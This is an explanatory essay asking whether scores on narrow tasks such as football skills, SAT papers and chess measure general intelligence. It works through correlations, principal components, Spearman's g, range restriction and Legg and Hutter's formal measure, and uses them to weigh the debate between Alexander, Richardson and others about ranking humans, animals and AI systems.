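# Whether general intelligence can be measured by performance on narrow tasks such as football

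## The football comparison and the terms it needs

Psychologists have long debated whether success at a narrow task is evidence of general intelligence, and people who forecast artificial intelligence now debate it too. A narrow task has fixed rules or a limited domain, such as chess, football or a single exam. General capability is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at a useful level. Forecasters who try to date the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) rely mainly on scores from particular tests, so their forecasts depend on how much they can infer from those scores about performance on other tasks.

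The underlying disagreement is about what intelligence is. Some writers treat it as one quantity, which would allow at least a rough ranking of people, animals and machines. Others treat it as a collection of abilities that can't be reduced to a single ranking. Both groups often use comparisons with sport to support their view.

### A quotient for football

Andrew Keenan Richardson, a machine-learning researcher, made the football version of the argument in *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 26 July 2023. He was answering Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a blog essay from two days earlier that defends "intelligence" as a usable general concept.

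Richardson asks the reader to list the skills that matter in football, such as dribbling and shooting, test a player on each, and add up the results. The total is the player's football quotient, or FQ, and he offers it as a counterpart to IQ. (Neither is really a quotient any more. Psychologists used to divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiply by 100. Modern IQ tests convert the raw score to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, of 15.)

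He thinks FQ would be a pretty good measure, with some flaws. A few invented scores out of ten illustrate these flaws.

| | Dribbling | Shooting | Heading | Tackling | FQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winger | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Central defender | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 24 |
| Goalkeeper | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Sprinter who has never played | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The winger and the central defender have the same FQ but almost no skills in common. Which of them is better depends on the weights, which the test's designer picks. If heading counts twice, the defender leads by 33 to 27, but if dribbling counts twice instead, the winger leads by 33 to 28. The choice of weights doesn't affect the order when one player is ahead on every skill, as the winger is over the sprinter, as long as all the weights are positive. So FQ is trustworthy for lopsided comparisons but fairly arbitrary for close ones.

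The goalkeeper's 12 is a fault of the battery, which has no test of goalkeeping. The sprinter's 9 may be a fair record of what she can do today, but it is a poor guide to what she could do after a year of coaching.

Sports scientists build scores like this. *Enhancing Physical and Cognitive Performance in Youth Football* combined each player's dribbling and passing results into a single skill variable, which leaves out shooting, heading and defending. *Predicting the defensive performance of individual players* gives a reason not to expect too much of any such score. It argues that football is unlikely to have a single formula for success, because short, agile players with good technique could do as well as tall, powerful players with less of it, though probably in different positions.

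The comparison runs together three questions that need separate answers.

- Can one number summarise ability within a domain? In football, this comes down to whether players who dribble well also tend to shoot, pass and head well.
- Does that number help to predict performance in other domains? Richardson guesses that FQ would give decent results for basketball players. It might. But football skills could hang together perfectly and FQ could still be useless for predicting who is good at chess.
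- Does what holds among people also hold among machines? Richardson imagines an FQ test with a written paper as well as a physical part, and guesses that the two would correlate moderately among American adults, whereas GPT-4, an OpenAI language model of the time, would do very well on the paper and could not take the field at all.

### Correlation, and how to read it

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. At 1, the scores lie on a rising straight line, so a player's dribbling score determines their shooting score exactly. At 0, the scores have no straight-line relation. Below 0, players who score high on one skill tend to score low on the other.

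Moderate correlations are easy to overestimate. Squaring a correlation gives the "variance explained", which is the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A correlation of 0.6 explains 36% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9%. If dribbling and shooting scores correlate at 0.6, a scout who knows a player's dribbling score can guess the player's shooting score with a typical error only a fifth smaller than if the scout had guessed the average for everyone. That improvement is useful, but too small to justify choosing a striker on dribbling alone.

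In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published the correlations among six measures of schoolchildren's performance: classics, French, English, mathematics, music, and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between music and pitch. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold, and they have found it repeatedly in mental tests with very different contents.

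Football skills come close to having one too. *Interrelationships Among Physical Fitness, General Motor Coordination, and Soccer-Specific Technical Skills* (Rocco, Amatori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 49 under-15 players from one provincial Italian club. They took a standard battery of ball-skill tests (juggling, dribbling, passing, shooting and heading), along with sprints, a jump, an endurance run and an obstacle circuit. With some exceptions, the ball-skill tests correlated with one another at between 0.4 and 0.8. This is about as close as anyone is likely to get to a real FQ test, and the skills clearly tended to go together at that club.

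### From many scores to one

When a set of tests has a positive manifold, one standard way to measure how much a single number can capture is to use the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the largest share of the differences between the people tested.

Take three tests, say dribbling, shooting and passing, where every pair correlates at 0.6. Put each on a scale where its variance is 1, so that there are 3 units of variance to account for. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal ones, and the component is just the total score. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the correlation for each pair:

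3 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 6.6

A total of three scores naturally spreads out more than a single score does. The usual convention corrects for this by making the squared weights add up to 1, which for three equal weights means dividing the variance by 3. That leaves 2.2 units out of the original 3:

(1 + 2 × 0.6) / 3 = 73%

So one number accounts for 73% of the variance. Each test correlates with that number at about 0.86, and squaring that correlation, as before, gives about 73%.

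This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even three uncorrelated tests would give a first component with a third of the variance, which is the share each test has on its own. The first component's share also depends on the number of tests, so "one component explains 70%" means little without that number. For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*, so ten tests at the same 0.6 give 64%.

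A positive manifold does not guarantee that one component will summarize the scores well. Rocco and colleagues needed three partly overlapping components to explain about 70% of the variance in their ball-skill and physical tests. Their sample of 49 players is small for this kind of analysis, which they call exploratory, so the exact number of components is tentative. Still, the result illustrates how an FQ could be informative but badly incomplete. Good players tend to be good at most things, but the total leaves out a lot of what distinguishes one boy from another.

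### The common factor, and g

A common factor is also a single number per person, but it accounts only for the correlations between the tests, not for what is peculiar to each one. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is the common factor multiplied by that test's "loading", plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and the model predicts that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

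When three tests all correlate at 0.6, each loading must be the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. The common factor then explains 60% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 73% because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the results are usually close with a large battery of tests, but with three tests they differ by 13 percentage points.

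Spearman named the common factor in human mental tests g. In his school data, classics had a loading of 0.96 on g and music 0.65, so the two should correlate at 0.62, the product of their loadings. The observed correlation was 0.63. Mathematics and pitch fit less well (0.50 predicted, 0.45 observed). Later psychologists, with more data, found pairs of tests that correlated much more strongly than a single factor allowed, so they added factors for narrower groups of abilities. g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given mental test. An IQ is a score on a particular battery of tests, so it differs slightly from g, but on the widely used Wechsler tests the two correlate at above 0.95. FQ would be related in the same way to a common factor in football skills, if there is one.

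None of this makes g a cause, because a common factor only summarises the scores, and different mechanisms could produce the same summary. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman's theory, proposed that the mind consists of very many small, independent units and that each test draws on a sample of them. If each test draws on a random 60% of the units, and all units count equally, any two tests will overlap enough to correlate at about 0.6. This is the pattern in the worked example, but Thomson's model contains no general ability. In football, dribbling and shooting could similarly both draw on balance, eyesight, leg strength and hours of practice. An FQ would then still work well as a summary, but it would not measure any single thing inside the player.

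A second limit on g matters when the test-takers are machines. A common factor describes differences across a group of test-takers, so a person can be high or low on g relative to other people, but it makes no sense to ask how much g one person or one chess program has in isolation. To find out whether machines have a common factor, researchers would have to test many machines on many tasks. Even if they found one, it might not be the same factor found in people.

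### Why the choice of group matters

Every correlation belongs to the group that produced it. Take eight players, numbered from slowest to fastest, and rank them on dribbling as well, with 8 as the best:

| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Speed and dribbling correlate at 0.90 across all eight players. If a club signs only the four fastest, the correlation among them is 0.60, and the variance explained drops from 82% to 36%. Nobody's speed or dribbling has changed, but the club has left out the slow, clumsy players who made the connection obvious. What remains is mostly small reversals, where a slightly faster player dribbles slightly worse. This weakening of a correlation within a narrow range of people or systems is called range restriction.

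Conversely, adding some 80-year-olds to a group of 20-year-olds will sharply raise the correlations between physical tests, because the 80-year-olds will do worse on nearly all of them. A weak correlation among professionals is therefore poor evidence that two abilities are unrelated in general, and a strong one in a very mixed group may reflect little more than age or health. Rocco and colleagues tested boys in a non-elite league. The same ball-skill tests would probably correlate less in a professional academy, which has already turned away most of the weak players.

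### The three positions

Alexander thinks intelligence is a single rough quantity that people, animals and machines have in different amounts. Richardson thinks it is a set of separate abilities that happen to go together in people, and that machines with very different designs have no single ranking. Others think intelligence should be measured by skill-acquisition efficiency rather than by scores on tasks. Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much skill at new tasks a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

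## The case for intelligence as one rough quantity

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander describes ordinary concepts as bundles of useful correlations. His main example is strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" stands for a long list of narrower claims: Tyson would beat her at lifting free weights, boxing and wrestling, and he has stronger biceps and a stronger grip. Each of these divides into still narrower claims, such as how their grips compare on a particular test on a particular day, so nobody could finish the list. The short sentence is useful because the narrower claims are nearly always true or false together, and this doesn't require any essence of Strength.

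Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger are harder to compare. If Tyson would win a fight but Schwarzenegger would lift the heavier weight, the question of who is stronger has no answer, and Alexander thinks insisting on one pushes the concept too far. He doesn't think such cases make the word "strength" useless, as it would be if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither had anything to do with winning fights.

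He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein would beat a toddler at arithmetic, riddles, reading and working out how to build things, so Einstein is more intelligent than the toddler. Comparing Einstein with Beethoven is like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger, since Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven at composing.

### How far a correlation of 0.72 goes

All this depends on the correlations being high enough. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and one of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. He argues that if "grip strength" is a sensible term even though the two hands' strengths correlate imperfectly, so is "intelligence".

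The comparison slightly favors the SAT, because both parts are timed papers that students take at one sitting, and Alexander himself lists test-taking skill among the reasons mental tests correlate. On the other hand, most students who take the SAT hope to go to college, and this range restriction probably lowers the correlation.

A correlation of 0.72 also makes it possible to say how distant two cases must be before a ranking is safe. Assume that SAT scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, and take two students, one of whom has the higher verbal score. The chance that the same student also has the higher maths score depends on the size of the verbal gap:

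| Verbal gap, in standard deviations | Chance of also leading in maths |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 99% |

When the gap between two students' verbal scores is small, it is hardly more useful than a coin toss for predicting who will do better on the other test. A gap of three standard deviations makes the prediction almost certain. To be fairly sure that one student leads the other on twenty different abilities, rather than just two, an examiner would need a much larger gap.

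So Alexander's figures support ranking people only when they are far apart in ability. He reads Garry Kasparov's reported IQ of 135 as a sign that mental abilities go together, but only partly. Correlations among people also don't show, on their own, that the same abilities will go together in animals or machines.

### Why abilities might rise together

To extend the idea beyond people, Alexander needs to explain the correlations. Different measures of strength correlate because age and illness weaken all the muscles, testosterone builds all of them, and athletes tend to train all of them. For human intelligence, he lists schooling, nutrition, lead exposure, age, genes and brain size, though brain size has a correlation of only about 0.2 with intelligence, which accounts for about 4% of the variance. To explain differences between species, he relies mostly on the number of neurons and partly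 on the length of childhood. He makes an exception for specialised instincts, such as navigation in birds.

He also points out that humans do better than chimps, cows and fish on both parts of the SAT. This is weak evidence, because a fish would fail any written exam, whatever else it could do. Adding fish to the sample raises the correlation between the two parts in the same way that adding 80-year-olds raises the correlations between physical tests. If the tests included some navigation, the species would rank less consistently.

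Alexander's argument about machines is better. It rests on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Researchers who tried to build expert knowledge into their systems, for example by having linguists write rules for language software, repeatedly lost to people who used a general learning method with more computing power and data. Alexander thinks that brains and large neural networks both work this way. In his view, a network that is bigger, better arranged or given more to learn from will improve at a wide variety of tasks together. That would explain why GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both the verbal and the maths papers.

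This gives machines a common cause for their abilities, much as health is a common cause of strong arms and strong legs. But the bitter lesson is about methods that work for many tasks, and a network trained only on Go positions will play only Go, however big it is. A single quantity should therefore work much better for comparing systems trained on similar data, such as successive GPT models, than for comparing systems trained on different data.

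Alexander wants the concept mainly to defend talk of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes good enough at designing AI to set off a series of rapid improvements. He compares this to someone strong enough to open a tightly sealed box of steroids, who can then take them and become stronger still. We can follow that story without a deep theory of strength. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and leaves whether one will happen to other arguments.

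### A formal measure

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) tried to replace the rough quantity with an exact one. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but different environments reward different things, so the goal can be anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer version of the paper, gives the example of a game with two coins. The player guesses whether the toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing one every time is the best policy if the coins are fair,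 but another guess may be better if they are biased, and a good player will notice the bias and switch.

The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where the symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat it purely as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, so it could be a person, a program or a dog.
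- μ is one environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and that pay out at most 1 unit of reward in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1. If the coin game offers half a unit in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, then always guessing one head with fair coins has an expected total of 0.5.
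- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. The weights have to be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that also fits those four numbers continues with 58.

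The weights add up to no more than 1, so every agent gets a single score between 0 and 1, and any two agents can be ranked. If there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned half the available reward in each would score about 0.079. A specialist that was perfect in the most complex one and earned nothing in the other two would score about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. They write in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

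Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It chooses its actions to maximise expected reward under these same weights, but no computer could run it.

### The weights come back

No computer can calculate Υ either. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, which would make the weights computable and solve at least part of the practical problem.

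K would still depend on the choice of idealised computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one machine to another provably changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program can always begin with a translator. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a 100-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this weakness in 2006, but expected it to make little difference for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

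Nine years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much difference the choice of reference machine can make. Their proof uses an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward after any other. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so that AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, they bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

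They also say that these machines are unnatural and that nobody would pick one in good faith. Their proofs don't show that switching from one ordinary programming language to another would change whether a dog ranks as more intelligent than Deep Blue. But nobody has a principled test for which machines count as natural. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard.

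Another theorem in the same paper bears more directly on Alexander's argument. In the football example, the winger outranks the sprinter under any positive weights because he is ahead on every skill. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this kind of lead over another across all computable environments. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. For example, a toddler would outscore Einstein in an environment that rewards only banging a spoon. Einstein's lead over the toddler therefore depends on first deciding which environments matter. That decision is usually easy when comparing people, since they live in the same world and want many of the same things, but the formula doesn't include this information.

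*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a mathematical paper on comparing agents, also objects that an agent's Υ score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Running a football club presumably takes more than 100 bits to describe. Υ would then mostly measure skill at very simple puzzles, and its value as a guide to anything harder would depend on how well that skill carries over.

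### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a joke paper dated 1 April, is the best-known reply to the argument that "more intelligent than a human" has no meaning when applied to a machine if no neutral weighting exists. It offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person, though a footnote concedes that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". One proof is that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. Another is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. According to this proof, there are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others.

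The conclusion is false. A cargo ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would think to use, so it doesn't matter that nobody has picked one.

Daniel Reeves addressed this question in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a July 2025 issue of his newsletter. Readers had objected that AI could not be placed on a single scale because it was then far better than people at chess and arithmetic but far worse at being a useful employee. Reeves accepts that intelligence has many sides. He defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find ways in which AI is less capable than humans. He says the date may be hard to fix, just as it is hard to fix the day when a growing baby becomes smarter than a chimp, but that it does happen at some point.

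He then concedes that adult humans aren't better than chimps at everything, but says this doesn't matter, because people can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon, and chimps survive because people let them. This argument is hard to reconcile with his definition of AGI, under which a single lasting weakness would delay AGI indefinitely. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped Reeves with the argument, thinks such weaknesses will last, and that AI systems, however skilled, will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. If Easwaran is right, AGI as Reeves defines it may never arrive, but the comparison with chimps would still hold.

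The parallel with size is a reason to doubt that the lack of a single measure of intelligence means no machine could be ahead overall. It doesn't show that AI will resemble the ship rather than the lamp post. There are only a few usual measures of size, so anyone can check the ship against all of them, but nobody can list every mental ability, and people with different purposes would list different ones.

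The lamp post example also shows how predictions can go wrong. Among adults, weight rises roughly with the square of height, so a tall person is probably heavy. For a six-metre lamp post, that rule gives about 800 kilograms, but a typical steel one weighs around a tenth of that. The rule fails because lamp posts aren't built like people. A forecaster who predicts a machine's other abilities from its exam results may be making the same mistake.

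### From the village idiot to Einstein

Some forecasts depend on the distances between ranks as well as their order. The best-known example comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He says that in everyday life people picture a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He would draw a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ only by what he calls "engine tweaks", while both are much further from a chimp. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be way off on the right.

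The disagreement matters because AI could pass through the whole range of human intelligence very quickly if Yudkowsky is right. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), written before his dispute with Richardson, Alexander imagines an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020, chimp level in 2030, ordinary human level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. He had found the argument very convincing until he saw the history of game-playing programs.

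In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) describes how chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, the research group Grace works with, puts the equivalent period for Go at around 25 years and reports that draughts programs went from a respectable amateur level in 1952 to world class in 1994. These cases are mostly board games, as AI Impacts warns, and all predate large language models. They show that the human range can be wide on a particular task, but they are a poor guide to how long a general system would take to cross it.

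Within many fields, the middle of the human range also seems to be much nearer the bottom than the top. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,800 for a world champion. If the median player is rated about 1,000, as some critics of Yudkowsky's scale assume, that player would take around 76% of the points against a beginner, and about 3 points in 100,000 games against the champion. AI Impacts gives similar examples from other fields. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

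Much of this spread must come from practice. A chess champion has spent years on the game and the median player hasn't, so a gap of 1,800 points could exist even if the two started with similar ability. AI Impacts concedes this too, and its evidence therefore leaves open how far apart people are in general capability.

It does undercut the inference from similar brains to similar performance. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can cover a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs. AI Impacts suggests that random harmful mutations may cause some of the variation in human intelligence. Breaking a part at random will often make a machine worse, but that is little evidence of how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. So Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right, because Yudkowsky is talking about design when he says Einstein's brain is almost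 the same as anyone else's, and Hofstadter is talking about achievement when he puts Einstein far to the right on the scale.

Even with a single agreed measure of intelligence, the distances between animals depend on whether we divide or subtract their scores. Alexander tries the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would suggest. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger if we divide (five times, against three times), but the step from chimp to human is larger if we subtract (5 points, against 2). Alexander doesn't know which comparison is right, and the quotient gives no reason to prefer either. Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially have the same problem. They also need a linear ordering of intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, because without one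 there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis.

Chess avoids most of this, since a gap in ratings corresponds to an expected result. Yudkowsky relies on that in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable from November 2025. Its Mr Humman thinks he is one of his town's top chess players because he is very good at one opening, and he looks down on Mr Neumann, whom most of the town considers its champion, as a mere all-rounder. Humman is ridiculous because the two can play each other, and the result reflects each of their skills according to how much it matters to winning. Physics and composing have no such shared result, so the fable doesn't help compare Einstein with Beethoven.

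## The case for many abilities with no single ranking

Richardson begins his case for separate abilities by imagining non-humans taking his football test, which has a written part and a physical part. He expects American adults' scores on the two parts to correlate, because many people learn the rules by playing, and people who like watching football probably kick a ball about sometimes. He guesses that GPT-4 could reach the 99th percentile on the written part, but it would be disqualified from the physical part and score zero. A trained monkey would fail the written part but might do all right on the physical part.

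Some invented marks out of ten illustrate how much two such entrants matter.

| | Written | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 4 |
| Person B | 4 | 3 |
| Person C | 5 | 7 |
| Person D | 6 | 4 |
| Person E | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 0 |
| Trained monkey | 0 | 5 |

The written and physical marks correlate at 0.60 across the five people. Across all seven entrants the correlation is −0.30, so a higher written mark predicts a lower physical one. Most of the change comes from GPT-4's zero. Without GPT-4, the correlation across the other six is 0.42.

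That zero may seem unfair, since a person paralysed from the neck down would also score nothing on the pitch, and nobody would count it against their intelligence. Richardson replies that GPT-4 lacked more than a body. It might ace the bar exam, but it couldn't represent a client over several meetings because it had no long-term memory. He also cites Voyager, a program that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing code. Voyager learned to mine diamonds but couldn't build a house, which he puts down to its poor vision.

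He thinks Alexander's SAT example hides this kind of gap. The verbal and maths papers cover different subjects, but both have written questions and require written answers, so anything that reads and writes well can attempt both. Seeing, remembering and moving differ much more than two school subjects do.

### Why people's abilities go together

Richardson thinks people have a common factor largely because their minds have the same overall design. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language, basic control of their limbs, a feel for how objects behave and the ability to pursue simple goals. An AI system can lack any of these. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car, though he accepts that "intelligence" is a useful word for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A participant in the discussion of the 2014 forum post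 *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* made the same point, describing g as a correlation between specialised parts of the mind that AI systems need not have.

A shared architecture explains why nearly everyone can attempt every test, but not why people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Every car has brakes and a radio, but a car with good brakes can have a bad radio. For abilities to correlate, something has to vary from person to person and affect many abilities at once.

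One reader who replied to Richardson suggested that g might come from the design of neurons. Each brain uses basically the same design throughout, but the design differs a little between people, so a better one would help with everything. This would fit the finding that g correlates even with reaction speed. The reader agreed that AI systems have no g of the human kind, but saw raw computing power as a huge exception. More computation and more efficient software could help machines across tasks, roughly as better neurons would help people.

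However, as with the network trained only on Go, more computation improves a system only at tasks it can already attempt or is learning. More computation could produce a common factor among systems that all take the same tests, and researchers can check for one using factor analysis. But it would not rank systems that take different tests.

### Which gaps have closed since 2023

Richardson wrote in July 2023, when the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text. OpenAI let ChatGPT users submit images that September, and in 2024 it added a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. By 2025 several companies were selling agents, AI systems that take many steps towards a goal the user sets, for example by operating a web browser. So leading systems now have vision and some means of pursuing a goal.

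In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel still listed manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes among the things AI systems struggle with. A chatbot still can't take part in the physical half of the football test, although robots with other software can.

Memory has improved less than the new features might suggest. An assistant that keeps notes can remember a client, but it doesn't become a better lawyer by handling the case. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He added that he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. In January, Demis Hassabis, the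 head of Google DeepMind, had told the World Economic Forum that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

Developers had to add image input and memory to products that lacked them, which supports Richardson's view that these are distinct abilities. But as the leading systems acquire the same parts, they can all attempt the same tests, which makes them more like people in the respect he thinks important. His explanation then gives less reason to doubt that the systems have a common factor.

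### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale. Under this model, a chess program is "narrow AI" and ranks below people even though it beats them at chess, and AI broadens until it reaches human level and then becomes superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead expect AI to skip the human-like stage. A system could be far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, and even within one task it might combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

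They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of people. The terms describe degrees of similarity to the human mind. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI systems have no such needs, and their makers set their goals.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of the argument using animals as examples. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, he names eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that they form a line from least to most intelligent. The magazine's writer adds that dogs read human tones of voice and gestures in ways that chimps can't, while crows use tools and dogs don't. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. This goes too far because, as the joke about supersized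 machines illustrates, a machine could be ahead on every ability anyone cares about.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful argument about weights. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. To turn this into one number, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, score the system on each and combine the scores. Suppose one way of doing this, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

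Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, and a measure of general intelligence that left it out would omit a large part of most people's thinking. But it isn't obvious how much spotting a cup behind a kettle should count relative to solving a verbal puzzle. Legg and Hutter set such weights by formula, but someone still has to choose the formula.

How much damage an arbitrary choice does depends on the correlations. Imagine ten tests on which every pair of scores correlates at *r*. One examiner adds up the first five tests, and another adds up the other five, so they have no tests in common. Their totals correlate at

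25*r* / (5 + 20*r*)

The numerator counts the 25 pairs of one test from each examiner. The denominator is the variance of each total, with every test scaled to have a variance of 1.

| Correlation between any two tests | Correlation between the examiners' totals |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 |

When abilities correlate at 0.6, the examiners will rank most candidates in a similar order even though they disagree completely about what to test. At 0.1, their rankings will have little in common. So the lack of a correct set of weights is a minor problem when abilities are strongly correlated and a serious one otherwise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly recognise this when they say that a single scale would lose a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

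Their evidence for weak correlations between abilities is stronger for animals and machines than for people. For people, they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that different intellectual skills correlate poorly. His view is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold, the repeated finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For animals and machines, their examples do support the claim. A self-driving car can't make a legal chess move when someone holds a board up to its camera, and the best chess program can't find its way to city hall. How strongly abilities correlate among AI systems of similar design has to be measured.

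### Odd failures and high scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two practical conclusions. The first is that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

Proponents of this view cite image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers can make a classifier misidentify the object by altering the picture in ways a person wouldn't notice. Some critics infer that the program never understood the category. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of these pictures that people can't see. On that reading, the program uses real information, but not in the way people do. People have blind spots too, and optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but nobody takes this as proof that humans aren't intelligent.

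The second conclusion is that a high score on one type of task doesn't show broad ability. Language models already score above the human average on some IQ tests. Even if people who score well on these tests tend to be good at many other things, a machine that reaches the same score in a different way may not be.

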